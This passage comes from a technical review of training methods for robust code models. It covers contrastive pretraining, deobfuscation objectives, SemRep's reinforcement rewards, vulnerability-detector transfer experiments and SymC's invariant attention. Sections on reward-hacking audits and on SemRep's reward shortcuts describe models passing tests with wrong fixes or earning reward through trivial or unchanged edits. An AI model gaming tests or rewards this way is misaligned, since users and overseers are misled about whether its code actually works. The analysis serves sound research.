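Zhang and colleagues add that contrastive learning needs large batches, which are hard to fit in memory with a large model. They trained their 350M model on 512 programs at a time, while ContraCode compared each program with more than 100,000 others. But batch size probably isn't the whole explanation, because Corder improved its encoders using only the negatives in each batch.

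CodeFort's sequence-level and token-level losses follow work by Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *CONTRACLM*, whose results suggest that the type of network matters too. They continued training CodeGen-350M and tested it on finding programs that solve the same problem, a task that does use average vectors. Sequence-level contrast raised the score only from 6.32 to 6.98 out of 100, while token-level contrast raised it to 8.44. CodeGen reads from left to right, so each token's vector reflects only the code before it. An encoder's token vectors reflect the whole program, which may make their average a better summary.

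That experiment was a weak test of training on variants because it used no transformed programs. Both halves of each positive pair were the same vector, so the loss could only push different programs apart. In code writing, the sequence-level contrastive loss raised the pass rate on HumanEval from 13.42% to 13.64%. Using both losses raised it to 14.63%, but that gain is only about two of HumanEval's 164 problems.

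### Fine-tuning on reworded prompts

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, provide newer evidence on the drawbacks of this kind of training. They altered only the wording of prompts and left the programs unchanged. They fine-tuned each of six base models (counting CodeLlama-7B twice, at two levels of numerical precision) 33 times, once on clean data and 32 times on altered data, for a total of 198 models.

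The table gives averages (%) on HumanEval, which show the small trade-off mentioned earlier.

| Fine-tuning | Original prompts | Altered prompts | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2 |
| Clean data | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| Altered data | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2 |

Clean fine-tuning produced nearly all the improvement on altered prompts, an even larger share than in CodeFort's experiments. Training on altered data added half a point, all of it from the two versions of CodeLlama-7B. For the other four models, the average pass rate on altered prompts was slightly lower after training on altered data than after clean fine-tuning.

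The relative drop can also shrink because a model gets worse at ordinary prompts. For StarCoderBase-1B, training on altered instead of clean data reduced the relative drop from 16.0% to 12.4%, but the pass rate on altered prompts also fell slightly, from 17.9% to 17.7%. The relative drop shrank because the standard pass rate fell more, from 21.3% to 20.2%. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six models, did worse by every measure after training on altered data. Its standard pass rate fell from 51.5% to 50.0%, its pass rate on altered prompts fell from 45.2% to 42.4%, and its relative drop grew.

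Mixing clean and altered examples worked best when 50% to 70% were altered. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) present an alternative to fine-tuning in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*. They compare a model's internal vectors for a prompt and an altered copy to find the layers most sensitive to the change, then edit those layers.

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues also tested StarCoderBase-1B on types of alteration it had not been trained on. Compared with clean fine-tuning, training on typos raised its pass rate on prompts with typos from 14.3% to 15.6%, but lowered it from 18.4% to 15.2% on prompts with changed words and from 18.9% to 16.6% on prompts with rephrased sentences. Training on a mixture of all three types gave pass rates of 16.6%, 18.5% and 19.2% respectively. These results cover one small model on 161 problems, but they suggest that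 training on one kind of alteration can make a model worse at handling others.

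## ObscuraCoder and SemRep: learning to produce equivalent programs

CodeFort barely improved code-writing models' robustness to renamed variables in the prompt. Another approach gives a model one version of a program and trains it to write an equivalent one. Contrastive learning also uses two versions of the same program, but it trains the model to give them similar internal vectors. Here the loss applies to the text the model writes, so the vectors can differ and the model can keep track of the names it needs for the next line.

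### DOBF: recovering names from structure

Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues (2021), in *DOBF*, introduced deobfuscation as a pretraining task. Their software replaces the names of classes, functions and variables with placeholders, and the model has to list the original names. With every name hidden, `sum` looks like this:

```c
int FUNC_0(int VAR_0[], int VAR_1) {
    int VAR_2 = 0;
    for (int VAR_3 = 0; VAR_3 < VAR_1; VAR_3++) {
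        VAR_2 += VAR_0[VAR_3];
    }
    return VAR_2;
}
```

The correct output pairs `FUNC_0` with `sum`, `VAR_0` with `a`, `VAR_2` with `total` and so on. (DOBF itself used Java and Python.)

Masked-token pretraining is easier than DOBF because many of the hidden tokens are brackets and keywords, which a model soon learns to fill in. If only one occurrence of `total` is hidden, the model can often copy the name from another line. DOBF hides every occurrence of a chosen name, so the model has to work out what the variable does. For example, it can identify a list as a queue if the program removes elements from the front, or as a stack if the program removes them from the end.

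Even a perfect model couldn't always find the original name, because `total` and `result` could both suit the same variable. When all names were hidden, the best model recovered 49.7% of them exactly.

Roziere and colleagues then fine-tuned a DOBF model for other tasks. Compared with masked-token pretraining alone, DOBF raised the code-search score from 0.308 to 0.383, where 1 is perfect. The share of correct translations rose from 35.6% to 40.0% for Java to Python, but fell from 45.4% to 44.1% for Python to Java. In clone detection, DOBF scored 95.9, slightly below CodeBERT's 96.5. These scores all measure standard accuracy, not whether learning to undo renaming made the model robust to it.

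### ObscuraCoder: translating in both directions

*ObscuraCoder* (Paul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models that write code. Its dataset, ObscuraX, contains about 55 million pairs of source files and obfuscated copies in C, C++, Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript. The obfuscator hides a random proportion of each file's names, up to 90%, so the model nearly always has some real names to work from.

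In about a quarter of the pairs, the software also hides the names of imported libraries, which breaks the program. Paul and colleagues did this to teach the model how programmers use libraries. They say the rest of the process preserves correctness with rare exceptions, but their examples suggest that failures are more common. In a TypeScript example with no hidden imports, the software renamed `map`, a standard array method, to `FUNC_0`, so the copy would crash. The two programs in such a pair aren't equivalent, although the pair can still teach the model to infer names from context.

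Each training example consists of one version of the file, a marker for the direction of translation, and the other version. Half the examples go from source to obfuscated code, and half go the other way. The model learns to predict the whole example token by token, as in ordinary pretraining.

Translating from obfuscated code to source includes DOBF's task, since the model has to supply the missing names while writing out the program. When translating from source to obfuscated code, the model can't predict which names the software replaced, but once it has seen `VAR_2` in place of `total`, it has to use `VAR_2` at every later occurrence. This trains equivariance, which CodeFort's models needed for renamed prompts.

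Paul and colleagues trained models with 255 million, 491 million, 1.2 billion and 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, along with an ordinary model of each size for comparison. Every model was trained on about 272 billion tokens, starting with the same 90 billion tokens of mostly English text. The table shows the training data for the second phase, in billions of tokens.

| Data in the second phase | Ordinary model | ObscuraCoder |
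|---|---|---|
| Source code | 152 | 64 |
| Obfuscated code alone | 0 | 30 |
| Translation pairs | 0 | 58 |
| Text and text mixed with code | 30 | 30 |

The ordinary model trained on the same 76 billion tokens of source code twice, for a total of 152 billion. ObscuraCoder replaced much of this repetition with obfuscated code and pairs of original and obfuscated code, which is useful when developers are running out of new code to train on.

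### Better at writing code, but not clearly more robust

The next table gives results for the 2.8-billion-parameter models. For the DOBF model, Paul and colleagues adapted DOBF to the same architecture and number of tokens. "Late training" means training the finished ordinary model on another 8 billion tokens of translation pairs. The first five rows are pass rates (%), defect detection is F1 (%), and the last row measures how many word pairs a generated summary shares with the programmer's own.

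| Test | Ordinary | DOBF | ObscuraCoder | Late training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing, five languages | 16.7 | 20.3 | 23.6 | 17.9 |
| Code that uses libraries | 10.8 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| ReCode, layout edits | 34.7 | 37.9 | 45.3 | 35.7 |
| ReCode, syntax edits | 26.2 | 29.1 | 36.0 | 26.9 |
| ReCode, function-name edits | 14.7 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 15.9 |
| Defect detection | 64.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 63.9 |
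| Summaries of code changes | 12.9 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 13.2 |

ObscuraCoder did much better than the ordinary model at writing code, whether or not the prompt had been edited. The larger CodeFort models, by contrast, did worse on ordinary code. After fine-tuning, ObscuraCoder's gains in defect detection and summaries were only about a point. DOBF did as well as ObscuraCoder in defect detection, and the two were close on most tests at the smallest model size.

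The comparison with DOBF is less equal than the token count suggests, because DOBF learns only from the list of names, while ObscuraCoder learns from every token in both versions of the program. Paul and colleagues regard this as an inherent weakness of DOBF, but ObscuraCoder's advantage may come from this additional training signal rather than from two-way translation. The comparison with the ordinary model may also be unequal, because ObscuraX deliberately includes solutions to programming contests, which resemble the short problems in the tests, and the ordinary model's data may have contained fewer of them.

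Late training brought little or no benefit, and Paul and colleagues conclude that a model needs obfuscated code early in training. But the late-trained model received only 8 billion tokens of pairs, while ObscuraCoder received 88 billion tokens of pairs and obfuscated code, so the amount could matter as much as the timing.

It is harder to say whether ObscuraCoder became more robust or just better at programming. On unedited Python problems, its pass rate was 26.3%, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary model, a relative gain of 37%. The relative gain was also 37% for both syntax edits and function-name edits, and 31% for layout edits. The tests used slightly different settings, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that editing the prompt lowered ObscuraCoder's pass rate proportionally less than the ordinary model's.

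Results for individual syntax edits point the same way. The table gives pass rates (%) for five of them, again for the largest models.

| Edit | Ordinary | ObscuraCoder | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 10.2 | 17.0 | 67% |
| For-loop to while-loop or back | 34.1 | 44.9 | 31% |
| Swapped operands | 36.2 | 47.6 | 32% |
| Renaming, plausible name | 36.0 | 45.0 | 25% |
| Renaming, random characters | 25.8 | 38.1 | 48% |

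The obfuscation software only changes names, so ObscuraCoder's training did not include the first three types of edit. The model still improved on all three. On the loop and operand edits, the gain was no larger than on unedited Python, so a general improvement in programming ability would explain it. Dead code remained a serious problem despite the large relative gain, but CodeFort, which trained on dead code directly, nearly eliminated the damage in its own tests.

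If training on obfuscated code has a specific effect, it should appear when variables are given meaningless names. At 2.8 billion parameters, the ordinary model's pass rate was 10.2 points lower with random names than with plausible ones, while ObscuraCoder's was only 6.9 points lower. At the three smaller sizes, ObscuraCoder's drop was larger than the ordinary model's, so the effect isn't consistent.

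Training on more data can bring similar benefits. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, an ordinary code model, has less than half as many parameters as the largest ObscuraCoder but was trained on about seven times as many tokens, and it did better on both code writing and syntax edits. Paul and colleagues found that the gains in code writing generally grew with model size, but their largest model is much smaller than current ones, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

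### How later models cope with obfuscated code

In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between 2023 and 2025 but did not train any of them, so their study provides no evidence on how much training on obfuscated code worsens performance on ordinary code. The best evidence on this is still ObscuraCoder's comparison with an ordinary model.

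The study shows how much robustness models can have without such training. The main task was to translate short C++, Go, Java and JavaScript programs into Python, both in their original form and after obfuscation by one of five methods, including renaming and adding dead code. GPT-4.1's translations passed the tests for 92.9% of the original programs and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 88.3% to 90.5% in the results table, though Wen and colleagues describe the change as a small drop.

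Translation is a fairly forgiving test because the model can choose new names for the program it writes. The input also included the benchmark's original prompt, which may have contained an English description of the task. Even so, a special pretraining objective seems less necessary for models that already lose only a few points.

Wen and colleagues also had each model restore the obfuscated program to a more readable form before translating it, which lowered the pass rate for six of the seven models. With this step, GPT-4.1 correctly translated 69.8% of the programs it had previously translated correctly only without obfuscation, but failed on 8.4% of those it had translated correctly both with and without it. The second group was much larger, so GPT-4.1's pass rate fell to 86.8%. Rewriting a program first can therefore lower the pass rate when a model hasn't learned to do it reliably.

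### SemRep: rewriting first, then editing

*SEMREP* (Li, Song and colleagues, March 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to produce equivalent versions of a program. The model writes programs, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. No transformation tool supplies the variants, so the model can change a program's algorithm as well as its names or loops.

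In the first stage, the model receives a program $x$ and writes a new version $x'$. The reward is

$$R(x') = 1.3 \cdot [x' \text{ compiles}] + 0.5 \cdot [x' \text{ gives the same outputs as } x \text{ on the tests}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, the model also receives an instruction, such as "fix a bug" or "make the program faster". The reward is then 1 for compiling, 0.3 for preserving the behaviour that should stay the same and 0.1 for passing the tests of the requested change.

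The trained model again works in two steps, first writing an equivalent program and then editing it. In one example, the instruction was to run a series of requests to language models in parallel. The model trained only on editing made the program faster but returned the answers in the order they arrived, so they no longer matched the list of models. SemRep first moved the code for a single request into a separate function, without changing the program's behaviour. It then edited the program to run that function in parallel and return the answers in the same order as the list.

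Li and colleagues mainly used QwQ-32B, an open model from 2025. They compared SemRep, which spent half its training steps on writing equivalent programs, with a baseline version of QwQ-32B trained for the same number of steps on editing alone. On EditBench, a set of real editing tasks, SemRep solved 57.4% and the baseline 53.7%. Judging by the scores, the test set has 108 problems, so the difference is four problems.

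The difference was much larger on KernelBench, where the model writes faster versions of programs for graphics processors. With 16 attempts per task, SemRep produced at least one correct program for 93% of the tasks and the baseline for 74%. When Li and colleagues made the baseline write an equivalent program first, without training it to do so, its success rate dropped to 59%. This agrees with the protected-code results, although the same change slightly helped the baseline on EditBench.

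### What the 6.7% robustness gain means

Following ReCode, Li and colleagues tested robustness by rewording the docstrings in EditBench problems, rewriting the code's syntax and changing its layout. They report a robustness gain of 6.7% over the baseline with equal training. The table gives the underlying results as percentages. Consistency is the share of problems whose outcome stayed the same after the alterations.

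| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9 | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| QwQ-32B, trained only on editing | 53.7 | 50.9 | 75.0 |
| GPT o4-mini | 57.4 | 53.7 | 83.3 |
| SemRep | 57.4 | 53.7 | 88.9 |

The reported 6.7% improvement is the relative difference between SemRep's consistency (88.9) and that of o4-mini (83.3), a commercial model from 2025. SemRep's consistency was 13.9 percentage points higher than that of the equally trained baseline, a bigger improvement than the one reported.

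The pass rates are less impressive. SemRep solved three more of the altered problems than the baseline, a gain of 2.8 points and a recovery fraction of 1. But it also solved more of the original problems, and the alterations lowered its score by 3.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. Its advantage is therefore that the alterations changed the outcome on fewer individual problems.

A model can be consistent, or invariant, and still give wrong answers. Li and colleagues had the models choose tokens partly at random, so some outcomes may have changed by chance. Running the original problems twice would show how much of the inconsistency comes from this randomness. They don't give separate results for the three kinds of alteration, and the model generated its own rewrites during training, so one can't tell whether any of the test rewrites were new to it. The "generalization" they report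 is to a type of graphics processor that was absent from training.

### What passing the tests proves

A program that passes SemRep's tests matches the original on the tested inputs but may differ on any other input. For example, the faulty while-loop from the introduction runs forever when it reaches a negative number, but it would pass and earn the full reward of 1.8 if every test array contained only positive numbers.

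Li and colleagues acknowledge that tests with poor coverage could train a model to preserve only part of a program's behaviour. For EditBench, they tested equivalence using the benchmark tests that the original program already passed. As with variants that a language model writes for labelled data, nothing about how the programs are generated guarantees that they are equivalent on untested inputs.

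Such failures are common in related training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempted bug fixes from a coding agent's training data. In 19.4% of them, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the bug report described. The problem also grows with the model's ability, so a test suite that is good enough for training one model may be too weak for its successor. In a separate experiment on 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%.

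Having a language model write more tests doesn't easily solve this, because 61.9% of the additional tests it wrote rejected the correct fix. Li and colleagues suggest symbolic execution, which analyses whole classes of inputs at once instead of running the program on one input at a time.

### Earning the reward with trivial edits

The easiest way to write an equivalent program is to copy the original, so Li and colleagues reject exact copies in the first stage. They still accept a copy with one renamed variable or an added comment. Adding a comment to `sum` would earn a reward of 1.8, the same as replacing its loop with a different algorithm. They intend the reward to encourage varied rewrites, but the formula doesn't measure how much the program changed. They argue that small edits may still help the model understand code, and leave open which kinds of rewrite are most useful for training.

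The reward weights create further shortcuts. A program that compiles but does something else earns 1.3 of the possible 1.8. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each program's reward with the average for several attempts at the same task. If four attempts earn 0, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.8, the average is 1.1, so training makes the two wrong programs that compile more likely, along with the correct one. This stops once all the attempts compile, because the wrong programs then fall below the average. In the second stage, the model can ignore the instruction and still earn 1.3 of the possible 1.4 by returning a working program unchanged.

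A stronger correctness check wouldn't remove the incentive for trivial answers. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned its reward when software proved that its program met a written specification. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned the same non-negative number could pass. If SemRep required a proof that the new program was equivalent to the original, that would rule out such a program, but a copy of the original with an added comment would still pass.

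Rewarding a model only for passing tests can also make it edit too much. *PreciseCoder* (2026) describes a model trained this way to repair faulty programs. Early in training, the model learned to pass by changing more lines. Given 200 programs without bugs, it left 30.8% unchanged at the start of training but only about 20.5% by the end.

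## Vulnerability detectors tested on transformations they were not trained on

Nearly all the gains so far were measured on the same types of rewrite used in training. InvPT's tests, for example, combine six known rewrites in new ways but add no new type. Risse and Böhme asked whether training a vulnerability detector on one transformation improves its performance on another. Their study, released in 2023 and published in 2024, tests this more directly than any experiment described above.

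### Training on one transformation, testing on another

A vulnerability detector predicts whether a function contains a security flaw. Risse and Böhme chose five detectors from the leaderboard of the CodeXGLUE benchmark, including the top two, and added GraphCodeBERT. All six are pretrained networks, and the largest has 222 million parameters.

They wrote 11 transformations:

- Two rename the function or its parameters.
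- One changes the order of the parameters, so `sum(int a[], int n)` becomes `sum(int n, int a[])`. This leaves any flaw in place, though every call to the function would have to change too.
- Three add or move code, by inserting a block that never runs, adding a second function and calling it, or moving the body into a separate function.
- Four affect only comments and layout. They insert a comment, insert whitespace, remove all comments, or paste in code from the training set as a comment.
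- The last applies one of the other ten, chosen at random, to each function.

None of them rewrites a loop or a condition.

Let $s(A, B)$ be the score of a detector trained on $A$ and tested on $B$, where $A$ is the training set and $B$ the test set. Write $A_k$ and $B_k$ for the same sets after transformation $k$ has changed every function in them. The algorithm measures every score against $s(A, B)$, the ordinary detector's result on ordinary code, and calculates three averages over the $N$ transformations:

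$$\text{test only} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \big[s(A, B_k) - s(A, B)\big]$$

$$\text{same} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \big[s(A_k, B_k) - s(A, B)\big]$$

$$\text{different} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_k \sum_{j \neq k} \big[s(A_k, B_j) - s(A, B)\big]$$

The first average is the drop in an ordinary detector's performance. The second is the drop that remains when training and test use the same transformation, and the third is the drop when they use different ones. With 11 transformations, the third average covers 110 pairs of training and test transformations for each detector.

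The main dataset, also from CodeXGLUE, contains about 26,400 C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU. The table gives each detector's standard accuracy (%) and the three averages in percentage points.

| Detector | Standard accuracy | Test only | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3 | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 |
| CoTexT | 67.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
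| CodeBERT | 65.1 | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9 | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| PLBart | 63.3 | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Average | 65.7 | −2.5 | −0.7 | −3.2 |

Training on the same transformation restored 69.0% of the lost accuracy on average, but training on a different one made the loss 30.2% larger. On the second dataset, VulDeePecker, which is scored by F1, training on the same transformation restored 66.2% of the loss, and training on a different one made it 77.5% larger.

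The 77.5% figure overstates the harm. Risse and Böhme calculated the percentage change in each detector's loss and then averaged the six percentages, so a detector with a very small initial loss can dominate the result. On VulDeePecker, CoTexT's loss more than tripled, but only from 0.6 points to 2.0. Different-type training increased the average loss across the detectors by only about a third, and it slightly reduced the loss for GraphCodeBERT (from 9.3 points to 9.1) and VulBERTa (from 8.2 to 7.3). The CodeXGLUE result is more consistent, with all six detectors doing worse by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

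### Why a different transformation made things worse

Training on one transformation might not help with another. For example, a detector trained on functions with a block of dead code can learn to ignore such blocks without learning anything about comments. But this doesn't explain why its accuracy should fall further.

The experimental design may explain this. The algorithm transforms every function in the training set, so the new detector never trains on ordinary code, while most of the augmentation methods described earlier keep at least some of the original functions. A detector trained only on functions with an extra comment may do slightly worse on any function that lacks one, regardless of what else in the function has changed.

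In an appendix that supports this reading, Risse and Böhme compare each of these detectors with its own score on ordinary functions and describe the losses as very similar to those of detectors trained on ordinary code. If so, training on a different transformation barely changed robustness, and most of the extra 0.7 points came from lower standard accuracy. The result still counts against augmentation, because the training did not protect detectors against other transformations, but it is only weak evidence that such training makes them more fragile.

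### Small averages and noisy labels

The average loss of 2.5 points is small partly because it includes changes that barely affect accuracy. Adding whitespace, renaming identifiers and removing comments each lowered accuracy by about one point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector. Pasting in training code as a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points, and adding a second function by 1.8 to 18.1. The detectors also had little accuracy to lose, because about 54% of the functions in the dataset are labeled "safe", and a detector that called everything safe would score only 11 or 12 points below the average of the six.

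The difference between −2.5 and −3.2 is less certain. With about 2,700 test functions, a single accuracy score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Averaging over many combinations reduces this noise only partly, because they all share the same test functions and baseline score. The difference between −0.7 and −3.2 is much larger and appears for every detector.

Many of the labels are wrong. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions that the CodeXGLUE dataset labels as vulnerable. They found a flaw in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on the other 9 within ten minutes each. Even a perfect detector would therefore disagree with the labels on at least a tenth of the dataset. They argue that this affects absolute scores more than comparisons between training methods, which seems right for the three averages, since they all use the same labels. Wrong labels could still affect what a detector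 learns. It can only fit a "vulnerable" label on a function with no real flaw by memorising superficial details, which a transformation can easily change.

The study also covers only one task, and its models are small and old by current standards, so it doesn't show whether a modern language model would transfer more from one type of rewrite to another.

### Training on a mixture

Risse and Böhme's other experiment is closer to how people would normally train a robust detector, because it uses several transformations instead of one. They left out one of the ten basic transformations, applied a random choice of the other nine to each training function, and tested on the one they had left out.

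This training restored part of the lost accuracy for all six detectors. It worked better than training on one transformation other than the one tested, but worse than training on the test transformation itself. These results are plotted without exact figures. Similarly, in Dong and colleagues' augmentation experiments, drawing from 18 refactorings protected CodeBERT better than any single refactoring they tried.

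Risse and Böhme conclude that augmentation helps only with the specific transformations used in training. The mixture result is an exception, though it is hard to judge how large. As they point out, some of their transformations resemble each other. When the test adds training code as a comment, the mixture still contains ordinary comments, so the type of rewrite isn't really unseen. Nothing in the mixture resembles a change in the order of parameters. The plot combines all the left-out transformations, so we can't tell from it whether the gains came mainly from those similar to transformations in the training data.

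The mixture also largely makes up for the lack of original functions in the training data. At least three of its nine transformations change only comments or whitespace, so at least a third of the training functions keep their original code. Some of the improvement over single-transformation training may come from these nearly unchanged functions rather than from the variety of transformations. Adding the originals to each single-transformation training set would separate the two effects.

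### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A robust detector should also change its answer when someone fixes the flaw. To test this, Risse and Böhme collected the repaired version of each vulnerable function from the FFmpeg and QEMU repositories. Their dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has about 13,100 pairs.

Detectors trained on the standard data averaged 65.7% accuracy on the standard test but only 43.4% on the pairs. A detector that gave the same answer for the code before and after the patch would score exactly 50%, because it would be right about one of the two. CoTexT (50.3%), PLBart (52.4%) and VulBERTa (52.7%) came close to this.

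The other three scored well below 50%, which is possible only if a detector often gets both versions wrong. If $R$ is the share of pairs in which both answers are right and $W$ the share in which both are wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{R - W}{2}$$

CodeBERT's accuracy was 29.4%, so $W$ exceeded $R$ by 41 percentage points. It therefore called the vulnerable version safe and the repaired version vulnerable in at least 41% of pairs. Patching the code often changed CodeBERT's prediction, but usually from safe to vulnerable.

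Standard training data contrast vulnerable functions with unrelated ones, so a detector can do fairly well by learning which kinds of function tend to have flaws. Training on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions raised average accuracy on new pairs to 59.8%, but these detectors scored only 55.9% on the standard test. Wrong labels limit what any detector could achieve on these pairs, because a patch can't remove a flaw that the original function didn't have.

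The pair test used detectors trained on ordinary code, so it doesn't measure whether training on variants makes a detector less sensitive to patches. Bug-injected negatives are meant to reduce that risk.

### Larger language models

Two later studies fine-tuned larger models to detect vulnerabilities and tested them on transformed functions. Neither study added transformed functions to the training data, so the results show how sensitive these models are to the transformations, but not whether training on one type of transformation would protect against another.

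In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using two training sets. One contains vulnerable functions and their patched versions, and the other contains the same vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones. They call it a "semantic trap" when a model learns what vulnerable code tends to look like without learning what makes it vulnerable.

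Models trained on unrelated functions had F1 scores of 78 to 84 on a test of the same kind. When the test contained patched functions instead, the models flagged about 94% to 95% of the patched functions as vulnerable. Their F1 was still about 73, but flagging every function would have scored about the same, because roughly 57% of the test functions were vulnerable.

Huang and colleagues also trained versions of each model that explain their reasoning before they answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations for the training data, using the correct label and the developer's description of the change. The table compares the two kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. "Unrelated" and "patched" describe the safe functions in the test. Both versions trained on unrelated ones.

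| Measure (%) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| F1, unrelated functions | 83.7 | 67.4 |
| F1, patched functions | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 97.5 | 63.4 |
| Patched functions flagged | 94.4 | 59.7 |

Reasoning greatly reduced false alarms, but mostly by making the models flag fewer functions of every kind. It only slightly improved their ability to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. Across the five models, the share of vulnerable functions flagged exceeded the share of patched functions flagged by 2.7 percentage points without reasoning and 4.5 with it.

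The robustness test used seven rewrites that overlap heavily with Risse and Böhme's, such as renaming, dead code, comments and whitespace. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for models trained without reasoning. With reasoning, most drops were no more than 1.1 points and a few scores rose slightly, even though training included no variants. This large apparent gain in robustness may partly reflect lower starting scores, which have less room to fall. Reasoning had already lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 on unrelated functions by 16 points, so the version without reasoning would still be well ahead even after a drop of 7.2 points.

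In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 34 billion parameters, most of them from 2023 or earlier. They tested some of these models on the structural rewrites that Risse and Böhme left out, generating 48,182 variants from 23,144 test functions. Splitting a compound condition into nested ones reduced performance by only 1.3% on average, while negating a condition and swapping its branches reduced it by 15.8%. They suggest that swapping the branches can put a lot of unrelated code between two statements that depend on each other.

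UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average, which Li and colleagues attribute to its contrastive pretraining. Yet in Risse and Böhme's CodeXGLUE tests, UniXcoder lost more accuracy than any other detector. The two studies used different data and transformations, and inserting a simple comment hurt UniXcoder much more than the others. If contrastive pretraining protected UniXcoder, it did so against rewritten conditions and loops but not against inserted comments.

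Changing only the layout of code can lower a detector's performance. PDBERT, an encoder that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on code with its line breaks intact, performed about 6.9% worse when they removed the line breaks from the test functions. This makes it more plausible that Risse and Böhme's detectors did worse because they had never trained on ordinary code. Replacing all variable names and strings with placeholders lowered average performance by only about 1%. The models raised fewer false alarms on such code but missed more vulnerabilities.

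### Building invariance into the network

Pei and colleagues argue that augmentation can't guarantee invariance, and that a program has too many possible reorderings to train on all of them. They propose instead SymC, a network that provably gives the same output when independent statements are reordered.

SymC modifies attention, the step in which a network updates each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

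$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j + d_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l + d_{il})}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors computed from the two tokens, and $d_{ij}$ encodes their relative position. If every $d_{ij}$ were the same, the network couldn't distinguish any two orderings of a program, even ones that behave differently. If $d_{ij}$ depended on the distance between the tokens in the text, as it does in many ordinary models, any reordering could change the output.

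SymC takes $d_{ij}$ from the program's dependence graph, where each statement is a node. An arrow runs from one statement to another if the second must come after the first, because it uses a value that the first sets, overwrites a value that the first reads or sets, or runs only if the first allows it. For two statements, SymC finds their nearest common ancestor in the graph and measures the length of the longest path from that ancestor to each statement. Half of the network's attention heads use the length for the first statement, and the other half use the length for the second.

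Consider this fragment:

```c
x = 2;
y = 4;
z = x + y;
```

The statement `z = x + y` depends on both `x = 2` and `y = 4`. For `x = 2` and `z = x + y`, the common ancestor is `x = 2` itself, so the distances are 0 and 1. The distances are the same for `y = 4` and `z = x + y`. Swapping the first two lines changes the text but not the graph or any of its distances.

By contrast, swapping the two statements in `x = 2; y = x;` changes the distances. In the original order, the arrow runs from `x = 2` to `y = x`, and the distances are 0 and 1. After the swap, `x = 2` overwrites a value that `y = x` has already read, so the arrow reverses and the distances become 1 and 0. The network can therefore distinguish the two programs, as it should.

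SymC also numbers tokens separately within each statement, so it keeps the order of tokens inside a statement but not the statement's position in the file. The attention layers are equivariant, meaning that after an allowed reordering they produce the same token vectors in a new order. The final step averages these vectors, and an average doesn't depend on order, so the prediction is invariant.

Pei and colleagues argue that augmentation can't guarantee invariance. They compared SymC with pretrained models but not with a model trained on reordered programs, so their experiments don't measure how close augmentation could come. The table gives F1 (%) before and after reordering, and the share of predictions that changed. The first three rows are for naming Java functions and the last three are for finding defects in them.

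| Task and model | Parameters | Before → after | Changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, SymC | 68 million | 36.3 → 36.3 | 0 |
| Naming, WizardCoder | 3 billion | 33.9 → 34.6 | 14 |
| Naming, CodeLlama | 7 billion | 31.7 → 31.4 | 18 |
| Defects, SymC | 68 million | 68.8 → 68.8 | 0 |
| Defects, UniXcoder | 504 million | 67.1 → 67.1 | 2.9 |
| Defects, CodeT5 | 770 million | 63.3 → 60.0 | 6 |

SymC did well for a small network with no pretraining. But in defect detection, UniXcoder was less than two points behind. Reordering changed few of UniXcoder's answers and left its score the same. SymC's guarantee matters most to someone who needs certainty, for example because an attacker might search for a reordering that hides a flaw.

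A further comparison suggests that respecting the dependence graph is useful in itself. Pei and colleagues replaced SymC's distances with either identical values or ordinary text positions, keeping the network the same size. At predicting which region of memory an instruction uses, SymC scored 14.5% higher than the version with identical values and 36.4% higher than the version with text positions.

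### Outside the guarantee

SymC's proof covers only reorderings that preserve the dependence graph, which is built conservatively. For compiled programs, the analysis treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, and for Java it rules out moving statements between blocks, so the guarantee excludes some harmless reorderings. None of Risse and Böhme's 11 transformations reorders independent statements, so the guarantee wouldn't cover any of them.

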